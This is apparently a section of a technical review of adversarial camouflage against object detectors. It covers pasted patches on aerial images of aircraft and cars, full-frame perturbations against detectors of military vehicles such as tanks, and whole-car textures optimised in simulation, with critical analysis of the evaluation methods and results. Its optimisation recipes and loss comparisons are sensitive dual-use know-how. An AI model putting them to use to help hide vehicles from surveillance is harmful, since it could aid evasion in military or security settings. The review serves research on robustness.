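The two measures also give opposite results for simulated weather. Adding rain, fog and snow to the search produced patches that lowered objectness less but AP more in all six comparisons. Woo and Lee judged from the objectness results that weather did not help. A patch that moves many cars just below the point where the detector ranks them correctly can lower AP more than one that pushes a few scores close to zero. Woo and Lee do not give a miss rate at a fixed threshold.

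With printed patches, the order reversed, and the roof patch beat the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that strips work only when they are correctly placed relative to the car, and that small positioning errors and partial occlusion spoil them. Their table of printed results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the photographs may not be new. Strips on the ground also stay behind when the car drives off, a drawback that digital tests can't show.

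In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the pattern a background for the plane, with the plane's outline cut out of it, so that the pattern is as close to the plane as possible and can be as large as the plane itself. They chose this design because larger and closer patches had worked better in earlier studies, and because a map of which pixels influenced the detector showed that the ground around the plane mattered.

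The search keeps the pixels inside the pictured plane's outline unchanged and alters only the rest of the square. During the search, the program pastes the whole square, including the pictured plane, next to real planes in the photographs. The detector finds both the pictured plane and the real ones, and the search lowers its scores for all of them. Lian and colleagues reasoned that the finished pattern would hide planes standing on it as well as planes nearby.

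When each detector was tested against its own digitally pasted patch, the background pattern lowered AP less than the benchmark's older patches beside the plane for eight of the ten detectors. The exceptions were Faster R-CNN and SSD. For YOLOv2, AP was 20.7% with the older patch and 62.6% with the background pattern.

How well a patch transfers also depends on the model it was computed on. Lian and colleagues found that the background pattern computed on YOLOv2 transferred badly, and suggested that a weak detector supplies too little information for a patch to defeat a stronger one. The benchmark's results with pasted patches fit this explanation. Among patches pasted on the plane and computed on a model other than the one attacked, the YOLOv2 patch was the least effective against Faster R-CNN, SSD and the Swin detector.

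### A faint pattern over the whole frame

All ten detectors in the benchmark were trained on the same photographs, so its transfer figures measure transfer between models but not between training sets. A test from TNO, the Dutch organisation behind the 2020 aircraft study, gives some idea of what happens when the training images differ. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, added a faint pattern to every pixel of a video frame, changing none by more than 8 on a scale of 255. An attacker would need the detector's weights to compute the pattern and access to the camera or its video stream to insert it. The attack is not camouflage in the usual sense, because paint on a vehicle could not reproduce it.

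Van Lier and colleagues used public footage of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a self-propelled gun, a pickup and an SUV. Each vehicle drives around a circle 100 m across, 1,000 to 5,000 m from the camera, and the researchers used the clips up to 4,500 m. The clips were filmed in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared, which records heat, by day and night. The researchers trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each of these three conditions.

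To test sensitivity to distance, they computed the pattern on daytime infrared clips from 1,500 m and applied it to the other distances. Average AP fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise left it at 0.55, and the same pattern with its pixels shuffled left it at 0.46. The reduction ranged from 78% at 2,500 m to 100% at 4,500 m, where AP was only 0.10 without the pattern. The abstract gives a median reduction of over 95%, but the median of the seven distances in the results is 90%.

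A pattern computed on an infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV reduced AP on the other seven vehicles from 0.62 to 0.02 in daytime infrared, from 0.63 to 0.08 at night, and from 0.70 to 0.19 in visible light. The effect varied most across vehicles in visible light, where the pattern cut AP by 96% for the pickup but by only 55% for the BTR-70, an eight-wheeled troop carrier.

These results provide little evidence about whether a painted pattern would work at several distances. A pattern laid over the frame is just as sharp around a distant vehicle as around a near one, whereas paint shrinks and blurs with the vehicle. The evidence for position and orientation is also weaker than the evidence for type and distance. Every vehicle drove the full circle in every clip, so the search always included every heading, and the team never tested the pattern on a heading or position left out of the search.

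The patterns worked much less well across sensors. When van Lier and colleagues applied a pattern from one condition to the detector and clips of another, AP fell by 2% to 42%. The visible-light pattern was the weakest, cutting AP by 7% and 2% on the infrared clips. All three detectors were YOLOv3, so knowing a model's design is not enough when its training images differ. The test changed the kind of image along with the detector, and two detectors trained on different colour photographs would probably be more alike than these. Still, an army's detector was most likely trained on images the attacker has never had, and no test that pastes patches onto DOTA images measures the effect of that difference.

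### What pasting leaves out

*ARMOR* treats moving from pasted to real patches as straightforward in aerial images, because little blocks the view from above and the camera angle matters less. However, most of what a pasting program leaves out would make the attack harder.

Pasted patches differ from real ones most obviously in colour and brightness. A pasted red can take the highest value that the image file allows, even on a plane in the shade of a hangar. Real paint cannot reflect more light than falls on it, and printing narrows the range further. The penalty for unprintable colours steers the search away from some of these values, but it doesn't match the patch to the light in a given photograph, and neither does varying the brightness at random. The programs also don't restore the shadow of a tail fin when they paste a patch over it, so the patch looks evenly lit where a real one would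 be partly in shadow.

Pasted patches are also perfectly flat. An Airbus A320 is about 38 m long and 36 m across the wings, so a patch a fifth as wide and as high as its bounding box would measure about 7 m each way. The fuselage is only about 4 m wide, so the rest of the patch would have to drop onto the wings, and a camera at any angle other than straight above would see the pattern bent and partly hidden. A flat pasted patch is more realistic on a fighter with a broad, flat back.

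Blur matters most for the smallest patches. When a program shrinks a patch to 5 pixels across, each pixel can keep a strong colour, while the lens has already blurred the aeroplane around it, so the pasted patch is sharper than anything else in the photograph. A noise control of the same size does not correct for this, because a real lens would also blur the patch's colour pattern, and noise has no pattern to lose. This weakens the suggestion that a 5-pixel patch might be enough to hide a fighter.

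Woo and Lee's simulated weather made cars without a patch harder to detect, lowering their AP from 56.2% to 34.2%, while AP for cars with the computed roof patch rose slightly, from 6.0% to 7.1%. The computed pattern's advantage over random colours shrank from 14 points to 9, so tests that leave out weather exaggerate how much the pattern contributes. The fog was added by image editing, and real haze over several kilometres may wash out colours differently.

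Pasting can also understate an attack, as it did with the background pattern. Lian and colleagues designed the pattern to lie underneath planes, but pasted it beside them because they could not fit the cut-out exactly around planes of different shapes seen from varying angles. They then printed it, stood 18 model aircraft at a scale of 1:400 on the prints and photographed them. YOLOv2 gave the models an average confidence of 0.86 without a pattern and found none of them on the pattern computed against it. With the benchmark's older patches beside the models, the average was still 0.77, although these patches had been far more effective than the background pattern in the pasted tests. The older patches also barely changed the scores when they had the same size and position as the new pattern, so a busy background alone doesn't explain the result.

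## Whole-car textures optimised in computer simulation

A patch pasted onto an overhead photograph always faces the camera, but the angle at which a camera sees a panel on a real car changes as the camera moves. From 10 degrees above the horizontal, a roof panel 2 m long looks only 0.35 m deep. A door panel looks half as wide from 60 degrees to the side as it does from directly opposite, and it is out of sight from the far side of the car. A drone circling the car will therefore see almost none of the pattern from some directions.

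Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, dealt with this by using a full-coverage texture, a pattern over the whole body except the glass, tyres and lights. An earlier method, Dual Attention Suppression (DAS), patterned only the roof, bonnet and doors of a simulated car, and the detector YOLOv5 still found 73% of these cars, compared with 92% of plain ones. To measure the effect of the extra area, Wang and colleagues ran DAS over the whole body, and YOLOv5 found 61%. Across four detectors, full coverage hid 11 to 19% more of the cars than partial coverage did. YOLOv5 found only 32% of cars with their own texture, so the way they computed the pattern mattered even more than its area. The comparison is not exact, because they copied the partial-coverage figures from the DAS paper and produced the others themselves.

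Covering the whole car also makes an effective texture harder to find. Each spot on the body appears at many sizes and angles, and a colour that helps hide the car from the front may make it easier to detect from the side.

### One round of the search

The search needs thousands of pictures of the car in realistic surroundings. Most teams take them in CARLA, a free driving simulator built on the game software Unreal Engine. Wang and colleagues used 12,500 training images and knew the exact camera position for each.

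The simulation represents the car as a mesh, a surface of flat triangles. Most of these studies use an Audi e-Tron, whose mesh has 23,145 triangles. The texture assigns colours to the triangles and usually starts as random noise. *FCA* then optimises it in repeated rounds.

1. The program picks a training image X and places a virtual camera at the same distance, height and angle from the mesh.
2. A renderer works out which part of which triangle lies behind each pixel and looks up its colour. The result is a picture O of the patterned car on an empty background.
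3. A separate network marks the pixels of X that show the car. With m = 1 on those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the program combines the two pictures as I = m × O + (1 − m) × X, so the patterned car replaces the original in the street scene.
4. The detector processes I, and the program computes a loss from its output. The loss adds up 0.05 times the overlap between the predicted and true boxes, 1.0 times the objectness score, 0.5 times the probability of the class "car", and a penalty on abrupt colour changes.
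5. As with a flat patch, the program works backwards from the loss and adjusts each colour of the texture T.

The last step relies on the chain rule:

∂L/∂T = ∂L/∂I × ∂I/∂O × ∂O/∂T

Suppose the loss rises at a rate of 0.02 as one pixel gets redder. The renderer took 70% of that pixel's colour from spot A on the door and 30% from spot B next to it, then multiplied the result by 0.8 for shading. The rate for A is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0112, and the rate for B is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0048. Both spots become less red, and A changes more. The factor ∂I/∂O is the mask m, which is zero outside the car, so pixels there don't affect the texture.

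Unreal Engine, which CARLA runs on, cannot compute these shares, so most teams take the scenery from CARLA and draw the car with a simpler, differentiable renderer.

Wang and colleagues also tried each part of the loss separately. Minimising objectness alone gave the weakest attack, with a success rate of 46% against YOLOv5, compared with 83% for class probability and 91% for box overlap. By contrast, Thys and colleagues found that minimising objectness worked best for patches that hide people. The two teams measured different things, since Wang and colleagues count a mislabelled car as a success and tested on detectors other than YOLOv3, the one they used in their search. The best loss therefore depends on whether the attacker needs the detector to miss the car or only to mislabel it.

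### Getting gradients out of a simulator

*CAMOU* got its gradients from the network trained to imitate the simulator and detector. In *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out that this network never renders the car, so its predictions can differ from what the simulator would show. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020) instead searched by trial and selection, without gradients. Liu and colleagues think the range of possible colours is too large for this search to find a very good pattern. Both early methods repeated one small tile over the whole car. This leaves few colours to optimise, but the same tile has to work on the bonnet, the doors and the boot.

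FCA optimises the colours directly on the mesh, so each part of the car can have its own pattern, but this makes the search much larger. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) write that such textures are slow to converge and that FCA's renderer cannot reproduce complex lighting.

DTA (2022) puts a learned network between the flat pattern and the picture of the car. The network imitates the effects that a realistic renderer adds to paint, such as shadows, and gradients can pass through it. DTA repeats a pattern and projects it onto the vehicle. In *RenderBender*, a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe DTA's successor, ACTIVE (2023), as an improvement for complex shapes. ACTIVE uses tri-planar mapping, which projects the pattern from three perpendicular directions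 and blends the results according to the way each part of the surface faces. The same pattern can then go on a different car without first flattening that car's surface into a map. Li and colleagues criticise both methods for doing the projection on the two-dimensional image, which distorts the pattern on curved panels.

### Light, weather and the parts without paint

A texture that works in evening light may fail at noon. RAUCA (2024) adds a network that estimates the light and weather from the street scene and applies them to the rendered car. Li and colleagues object that RAUCA makes this adjustment after the car has been turned into a flat image, so it cannot show the shadows that one part of the body casts on another or the shine of a particular paint. A later version, RAUCA-E2E (2025), directly optimises a flattened map of the car's surface to reduce errors in how the renderer samples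 colours.

PAV-Camou, a method by Liu and colleagues, uses two renderers to draw different parts of the picture. CARLA's physically based renderer, which simulates how light reflects from materials, draws the street, wheels and windows. A differentiable renderer draws only the patterned panels. To find those panels, the program paints them one shade of grey and the rest of the car another, renders the car in dim light without highlights, and separates the two shades at a threshold. The team also adjusted the flat map of the car's surface by hand in modelling software, because a poor map stretches the pattern when someone prints it and sticks it on the car.

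This makes the pattern's surroundings more realistic, but the pattern itself still comes from the simpler renderer, with random changes in brightness and contrast. Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of the second renderer only on a model car.

### Views that pull in different directions

*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines optimisation that averages the gradients from several views. A distant car fills fewer pixels than a nearby one, so a round of optimisation changes only scattered points on its texture instead of most of the visible surface. The paper's remedy, gradient calibration, copies the gradient of each sampled point to its unsampled neighbours within a set radius. Against YOLOv3, it lowered AP from 11.8% to 3.5%.

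They also treat the conflict between viewpoints. The program ranks the views in a batch by loss, so that the view from which the car is easiest to detect comes first. It then removes from each later gradient g the part that runs along the gradients h already processed:

g′ = g − Σ (g · h / |h|²) h

For example, suppose a texture has two colours and is optimised for two views. The harder view has the gradient (1, 0) and the easier one (−0.8, 0.6), so they push the first colour in opposite directions. A plain average gives (0.1, 0.3), which barely changes that colour. The procedure changes the easier view's gradient to (0, 0.6), and the average becomes (0.5, 0.3). The harder view now improves five times as fast, but the easier view gets worse because the new average points partly against its original gradient. In some later round, the easier view will become the harder one and get priority.

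The second remedy alone lowered AP only to 8.6%, while the two together lowered it to 2.2%. On Faster R-CNN, a detector the search had not used, the two together lowered AP from 41.0% to 14.6%. They add about a quarter to the time of each round, which took 0.12 seconds on one graphics processor.

### Splatting and the hardest views

All these methods start from a simulator's model of a car, whereas 3D Gaussian splatting builds the model from photographs. It represents an object as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and adjusts their position, size, colour and transparency until images rendered from the cloud match the photographs. An attacker could in principle photograph the real target from all sides and compute a texture for it.

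PGA applied this in 2025, but its search lowered the detector's score by giving the same blob different colours for different cameras, which no paint can do. Ordinary splatting allows this because it reproduces reflections by letting a blob change colour with the viewing direction. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) solved the problem by giving each blob a base colour that stays the same from every direction, along with a roughness, a metallic value and a surface direction, and calculating its appearance from the light in the scene. The search changes only the base colour. *R-PGA* reconstructs only the car in this way, because the method failed on whole scenes, whose edges appear in few photographs. An image-translation network relights the background to match.

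R-PGA also departs from plain averaging over views, which can produce a texture that always fails from one direction. Lou and colleagues mapped where three earlier textures failed and found that the failures clustered at the same camera angles, whatever the pattern. They put this down to the car's shape and to the parts without a pattern. Their program keeps a difficulty score s for each combination of angle, distance and lighting. After a round with loss L, the score becomes 0.5 s + 0.5 L, and the program then picks combinations with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is set to 1. They show that this amounts to minimising

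J = τ log Σ exp(Lᵢ/τ)

which is never smaller than the worst single loss. In effect, they say, the method optimises a bound on the worst case.

With τ = 1 the bound is loose. For 1,000 combinations, J can exceed the worst loss by up to 6.9, while a confidence score never exceeds 1. If the loss for one combination is a single image's confidence, then once the high starting scores no longer affect its choices, the program picks the hardest combination at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest. This favours difficult views but is far from optimising for the worst one. The preference still helped, lowering mean AP over six detectors from 9.7% to 6.8%.

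### Results under a common test

Researchers usually test a finished texture by putting it on the car in CARLA and photographing it from all sides. Liang and colleagues took a picture every 2 degrees around the car at eight camera elevations from 0 to 60 degrees. They also tested five distances from 5 to 15 m and five kinds of weather, including night and fog. The table gives AP at an IoU of 0.5, in per cent, for YOLOv3, the detector they used to search for the texture.

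| Texture | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 45.3 |
| FCA | 93.4 | 64.1 | 70.2 | 39.8 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| RAUCA | 38.7 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Gradient calibration | 12.5 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full circle at 2-degree steps contains 181 pictures if the starting view is counted twice, and most of the AP figures for patterned cars are whole multiples of 1/181. AP here therefore seems to be almost the same as the share of pictures in which the detector finds the car. The 11% advantage over RAUCA across angles, which the abstract reports as a higher attack success rate, is a difference in AP.

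Every texture is least effective at ground level. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the tyres, which have no pattern and are strong cues for the detector. The textures seem more effective from above, but at 60 degrees YOLOv3 also missed more than half the plain cars. This table's averages match the paper's columns for 10 m and for sunset, so the table probably covers only that distance and light. At noon, RAUCA's AP was 29.6% instead of 13.2%, and gradient calibration's was 5.3% instead of 2.2%.

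Lou and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in March 2026. They photographed the car from every 20 degrees around it, at ten elevations from level to straight overhead, at distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m, and in six kinds of weather, giving 4,320 images for each texture. They optimised each texture against YOLOv3 and tested it on that detector and five others. The table shows AP in per cent for eight of their nine methods.

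| Texture | YOLOv3 (target) | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR | PVT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 74.0 | 57.1 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 63.0 |
| FCA | 49.8 | 65.5 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 68.8 | 50.0 |
| DTA | 34.6 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 31.4 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 35.8 |
| ACTIVE | 19.3 | 37.5 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 | 41.6 | 25.5 |
| RAUCA | 18.7 | 36.4 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 24.8 |
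| Gradient calibration | 12.1 | 30.8 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 35.6 | 19.4 |
| PGA | 3.2 | 30.2 | 6.2 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 33.8 | 15.7 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 3.9 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| R-PGA | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 6.8 |

The last column is the simple mean of the six detectors' results. The paper's averages are up to 3.4 points lower in seven of the nine rows but give the same order.

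YOLOv3 finds only about half of the plain cars in this test. Half of the camera elevations are 50 degrees or more, and all six detectors were trained on COCO, a public set of everyday photographs that contains few cars seen from above. Liu and colleagues found that their detector labelled a car seen from overhead as a "cell phone", so they excluded elevations over 45 degrees from their own data. An AP of 2% in the R-PGA table is therefore a fall from 52%, and some of the cars in the test would have gone undetected without camouflage.

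Lou and colleagues reconstructed the car from CARLA images to make this comparison fair to the other methods. The table therefore does not test splatting's main attraction, that it can start from photographs of a real car.

### Detectors that played no part in the search

The best R-PGA texture transfers well to four of the five detectors not used in the search, but poorly to the fifth, a transformer called PVT, which still reaches 25% AP. It transfers even less well to larger models. Lou and colleagues also tested GLIP, which links regions of an image to text descriptions, and a model they call DINO. R-PGA lowered GLIP's AP from 93.9% to 67.5% and DINO's from 89.9% to 74.2%, while FCA left DINO at 89.0%. Detectors like these would still find the car most of the time. Five of the column labels in that part of the paper do not match the main results, so it is hard to tell which figures belong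 to the other methods.

Liu and colleagues report much better transfer to a detector also named DINO. On a simulated Chevrolet Impala, a texture computed against Faster R-CNN lowered the share of cars that DINO found from 87% to 10%. The two papers may have used different models or versions, and their test images differ. But the gap between 10% and 74% is too large to treat either figure as a general result about that detector.

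Their table is more useful for its control, in which they covered the car's panels with random coloured squares and tested the same detectors. The random texture changed detection by 2 to 17 points for most of them, but for the transformer DETR it cut detection from 89% to 44%. A computed texture that brought DETR down to 40% would therefore look impressive compared with a plain car, but would be only 4 points better than random squares. The comparison tables of Liang and colleagues and of Lou and colleagues both include DETR or a close relative, but neither has a random control.

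As in the aircraft tests, most of these figures measure transfer between models that share a training set.

### The same texture in different hands

New papers usually re-test older methods, and the results vary widely. Wang and colleagues report that FCA lowered detection by Faster R-CNN from 86% to 34%, while Liang and colleagues found a fall from 96% to 68%, Liu and colleagues from 87% to 73%, and Lou and colleagues from 57% to 35%. When Liu and colleagues limited FCA to the panels their own pattern covers, it did slightly worse than random colours against YOLOv3, the detector it targets (77.9% detection with FCA, 75.7% with random colours).

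Some of the variation arises because the papers use different cars, distances and lighting, and because Wang and colleagues report the percentage of cars detected while the others mostly report AP. Liu and colleagues also had to recompute the texture for the Impala, and a method rarely works as well with settings chosen for another car. But researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, and each of the four papers reports the best results for its own method.

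Gradient calibration offers a check on this because three of its authors also worked on R-PGA and had little reason to run it badly. Its AP on YOLOv3 still rose from 2.2% in its own paper to 12.1% in the R-PGA paper, even though the plain car became harder to detect. Wider test conditions can apparently account for a change of that size.

Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) tested the published textures of CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA in *ALLUDE*, an evaluation system that links a recent version of Unreal Engine to a differentiable renderer. They fitted the textures unchanged to the Audi e-Tron and ran the detector DETR on the footage, with a plain car and a random-noise texture as controls. They also tested their own texture, which they had computed against DETR for a single elevated view at noon.

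With a fixed camera, RAUCA reduced AP to zero in all nine kinds of weather. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the camera stays in one place for 48 frames, so each kind of weather amounts to little more than one view, and most results are close to 0 or 100%. Random noise also hid the car completely at night and almost completely at dusk. The moving-camera test is a better measure.

| Texture | Flyover, 6–30 m | Tight orbit, 5–10 m | Wide orbit, 20–30 m |
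|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Random noise | 64 | 70 | 95 |
| CAMOU | 76 | 70 | 97 |
| FCA | 82 | 76 | 86 |
| RAUCA | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| ALLUDE's own | 78 | 76 | 95 |

The figures are AP in per cent at noon. CAMOU did no better than noise on any of the three paths, and FCA beat noise only on the wide orbit. RAUCA beat noise by 9 and 11 points at close range and by 46 points on the wide orbit. ALLUDE's texture did worse than RAUCA, so its developers are very unlikely to have biased the test in their favour.

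Phute and colleagues conclude that tests from fixed viewpoints overstate these attacks. Their own fixed-camera results support this, but the criticism is less convincing when applied to Liang and colleagues, whose rings of closely spaced pictures cover the same angles as an orbit. DETR processes each frame separately, so movement itself makes no difference to it. Liang and colleagues measured an AP of 13.5% for RAUCA on DETR, probably at sunset, compared with 59% on Phute and colleagues' tight orbit at noon. The two tests differ in light, distance and the use of the newer graphics engine, and the results do not show which matters. RAUCA was already less effective at noon in the older simulator.

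### One car, one simulator, one old target

Most of the evidence is from one car, the Audi e-Tron. Liu and colleagues used an Impala, and Hull and colleagues report that DTA used a Tesla Model 3. Hull and colleagues also note that the field has concentrated on cars in driving scenes and largely ignored drones. A flattened texture fits only the mesh it came from, and there is little evidence on how results carry over to vans or lorries. *TACO*, which used a simulated truck, is an exception.

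Phute and colleagues ran new searches on 100 random combinations of object, camera path, weather, detector and search method, and excluded 14 in which the detector missed the untouched object. The attack brought AP below 50% for 8 of 10 buses, 4 of 8 cars and 1 of 10 pedestrians. The type of object explained more of the variation than any other factor, but each object appeared in only one scene, so some of the difference may be due to the scene.

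A subtler weakness is that the same simulator, CARLA, supplies both the backgrounds used to optimise the texture and the images used to test it. R-PGA's network for relighting backgrounds was also trained on CARLA images. A texture can therefore benefit from peculiarities in how CARLA draws streets and paint. Most of these teams did the usual check, which is to print the texture and test it on a model car.

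Most of these searches target YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. Researchers keep using it so that they can compare new results with old ones, but an attacker could choose a newer detector. A search against a newer detector might produce textures that work better on related detectors than the transfer figures suggest, or it might fail more often. In the ALLUDE searches, attacks succeeded in 38% of the combinations with YOLOv11, 48% with DETR and 56% with Faster R-CNN, but the samples were too small to show whether the newer models are more resistant.

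For aerial detection, the training photographs matter more than the age of the model. The attacks work best at high camera angles, where detectors trained on COCO struggle with any car. None of the textures in this section has been tested against a detector trained on drone footage, which would include thousands of cars seen from above. The cameras were also at most 20 m away in the tests by Liang and colleagues and by Lou and colleagues. At 40 m, the height from which Woo and Lee photographed their street, a car is half as long in the image as at 20 m, and much of the textures' fine detail would blur.

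## Tests on scale models and projected scenes

Researchers who test printed textures on model cars mostly use 1:24 miniatures. At that scale, a 4.9 m Audi e-Tron is about 20 cm long, and the textures for its panels fit on a few sheets of sticker paper. Researchers can then compare half a dozen patterns on the same model in the same light, which would take half a dozen full wraps on a real car.

The procedure varies little between studies. Researchers flatten the texture into a map of the bodywork, print it and stick it onto the model. They photograph the model from all sides at a few camera heights and distances, then repeat this for each competing pattern and for the plain model. They then run a detector trained on photographs of real cars on the pictures. Each picture normally shows one car, so AP is again close to the share of pictures in which the detector finds the car.

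Photographs of the plain model are essential because a detector may perform poorly on a toy whatever its paint, as YOLOv5 did in Di and colleagues' test.

### The 1:24 Audis

Liang and colleagues tested their gradient-calibration texture, which had lowered YOLOv3's AP to 2.2% in simulation, on a 1:24 scale model of an e-Tron. They photographed the model at three elevations and three distances and published the results as a chart, but did not state the AP values or the number of photographs in the text. They report that the texture worked less well than in simulation and was again weakest from low angles.

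They also found that AP fell as the camera moved away, and suggested that the detector itself gets worse at longer range. In simulation, the texture's AP had risen slightly with distance, from 1.2% at 5 m to 3.9% at 15 m. If the detector does get worse at longer range, AP would fall with any paint, so the fall would not be evidence that the camouflage improves with distance.

A 2026 test by Lou and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, gives figures for the same texture. They put six textures on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and photographed each about 1,200 times, from 20 to 50 cm away, at elevations of 30 and 60 degrees and in three levels of light. The only detector was YOLOv3, which they had also used to compute the textures. The table gives AP in per cent, alongside the results of their simulated test. GRAC is another 2025 texture from the same group.

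| Texture | Simulation | Model, strong light | Model, normal light | Model, low light | Model, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| DTA | 34.6 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 90.7 | 83.3 |
| GRAC | 15.2 | 61.4 | 45.0 | 81.6 | 62.7 |
| Gradient calibration | 12.1 | 63.5 | 23.5 | 81.5 | 56.2 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2 | 36.1 | 22.1 | 45.3 | 34.5 |
| ACTIVE | 19.3 | 34.7 | 24.3 | 39.6 | 32.8 |
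| R-PGA | 2.3 | 30.3 | 18.5 | 36.4 | 28.4 |

YOLOv3 missed many plain cars in the simulated test, so the fairest baseline for each attack is the plain car in the same test. R-PGA cut AP by 96% relative to the plain car in simulation and by 69% on the scale model. Gradient calibration cut it by 77% and 38%.

Gradient calibration worked much less well in low light, where AP was 81.5%, than in normal light, where it was 23.5%. Liang and colleagues had measured an AP of only 1.9% for it on a simulated night. The plain model was equally easy to detect at all three light levels, so low light seems to have weakened the pattern rather than the detector. The camera may be responsible, since phones and compact cameras smooth away noise in dim light, which would also remove some of the pattern.

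The order of the textures was close to the order in simulation, except that ACTIVE rose from fifth place to second. Lou and colleagues claim that R-PGA leads its best rival, which they name as RAUCA-E2E, by 6.1 points. By their own figures, however, ACTIVE did better than RAUCA-E2E, and R-PGA leads ACTIVE by only 4.4 points.

Their test didn't include a model covered in random colours. DTA is a rough substitute because it also covers the model in an unfamiliar print, and it lowered AP by only 8 points. An unfamiliar appearance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the much larger drops from the best textures.

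### A 1:18 model and more detectors

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) uses a scale model to test whether an attack transfers to other detectors, which Lou and colleagues tested only in simulation. Its method, JMOF, computes one texture against four detectors at once. The researchers printed the texture on matte film and wrapped a 1:18 model in it. The attack succeeded in 65.7% of cases against those four detectors (76.8% in simulation), 72.8% against a group of convolutional networks (82.1% in simulation) and 70.6% against a group of transformers (80.0% in simulation).

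A loss of about ten points is much smaller than R-PGA's, but the two tests use different measures. JMOF's success rate is the share of pictures in which the car's score falls below 50%. As worded, this includes pictures in which the plain model would also have scored below 50%. The paper says only that the angles, distances and surroundings varied, and it gives neither the plain model's rate nor the number of photographs alongside the results. Its figures therefore don't show how much of the 70% comes from the pattern.

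### Scenes thrown by a projector

A projector can put a new pattern on a scale model without printing anything. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, uses a projector in a four-step test of vehicle images that a generative model has restyled to suit the vehicles' surroundings.

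1. The team projects an original photograph onto a surface that has a 3D-printed object where the vehicle appears.
2. A phone beside the projector photographs the result, and the detector Faster R-CNN scores the vehicle.
3. The software computes a camouflaged version of the vehicle from the phone's picture and puts it back into the original background.
4. The team projects the edited scene onto the same object, photographs it again and runs the detector again.

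Half of the test uses LINZ, a set of aerial photographs of New Zealand in which one pixel covers 12.5 cm of ground, so it comes closer to aerial detection than the model-car tests do. The team projected these photographs onto a whiteboard with a printed car 180 mm long fixed to it, a scale of about 1:25 for an ordinary saloon. The other half uses everyday photographs from COCO, projected onto printed reliefs that the team had reconstructed from the photographs.

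The team tested 15 images, nine from LINZ and six from COCO. In five of the LINZ images, the team styled the vehicle after something typical of the scene, such as a field, and in the other four after its immediate surroundings. The COCO images were split evenly between the two styles. The scores barely changed when the team photographed the plain projection, so the projector alone did not hide the vehicles. The detector missed the camouflaged vehicle in all 15 images, an attack success rate of 100%. The team reported this rate because it considered AP unreliable on so few images, where a single box can shift the whole precision-recall curve.

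The result depends heavily on the threshold. The team set it at the value that best balanced precision and recall on separate images, which was 0.948 for LINZ and 0.806 for COCO. The reported scores of the camouflaged vehicles were at most 0.55 and 0.22 for the two styles on LINZ, and at most 0.71 for the COCO vehicles styled after their surroundings. The detector did not find the other COCO vehicles at all. At JMOF's cut-off of 50%, some of the 15 might count as detected. On LINZ, though, the gap between 0.948 and 0.55 is wide enough to suggest a real effect.

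The test is also easier for the attacker than one with a painted car would be. The software computed each pattern for one picture, and the phone then photographed the pattern from almost the same position, so no pattern had to work from a second angle. The room was nearly dark, so the projector supplied almost all the light and controlled the colour of the vehicle and the ground around it, whereas paint outdoors has to work in whatever light falls on it.

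### What a miniature changes

Distances scale with the model, so a photo of a 1:24 model car taken from 20 to 50 cm shows it from the same angles, and at the same size in the frame, as a photo of the real car taken from 4.8 to 12 m. Even from 12 m, a real car seen from the side fills about a quarter of the width of a phone's picture. To imitate a drone at 120 m, the phone would have to be 5 m from the model, which would then fill less than 3% of the width. Lou and colleagues' results therefore apply to roadside cameras and very low drones. The 1:400 model aircraft that Lian and colleagues photographed are better suited to aerial views, since a photo taken 30 cm from them corresponds to one taken 120 m from a real aircraft.

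Scale models don't reproduce the effect of haze, because the camera views them through only a few centimetres or metres of air. If visibility is 10 km, meaning that 2% of an object's contrast against its background remains at that distance, haze removes about 5% of the contrast over 120 m and 54% over 2 km. This hardly matters for a low drone on a clear day, but tests on miniatures can't reproduce how haze changes a pattern seen from several kilometres.

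Outdoors, the sun and sky cast shadows on a scale model in the same proportions as on a real car, but an indoor lamp does not. A lamp 5 cm wide and 1 m away produces shadow edges about five times softer than the sun's and lights the near end of a 20 cm model up to 44% more strongly than the far end. It also doesn't reproduce the blue light from the sky, which fills the shadows and falls mostly on the roof and bonnet, the panels an aerial camera sees best.

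JMOF's film and the printed cars in the projector test are matte, so they spread light evenly. On glossy bodywork, reflections of the sun and sky cover parts of the pattern, and the covered parts move as the camera moves. Tests on matte miniatures therefore overstate how well the pattern works only if the full-size car would be glossy.

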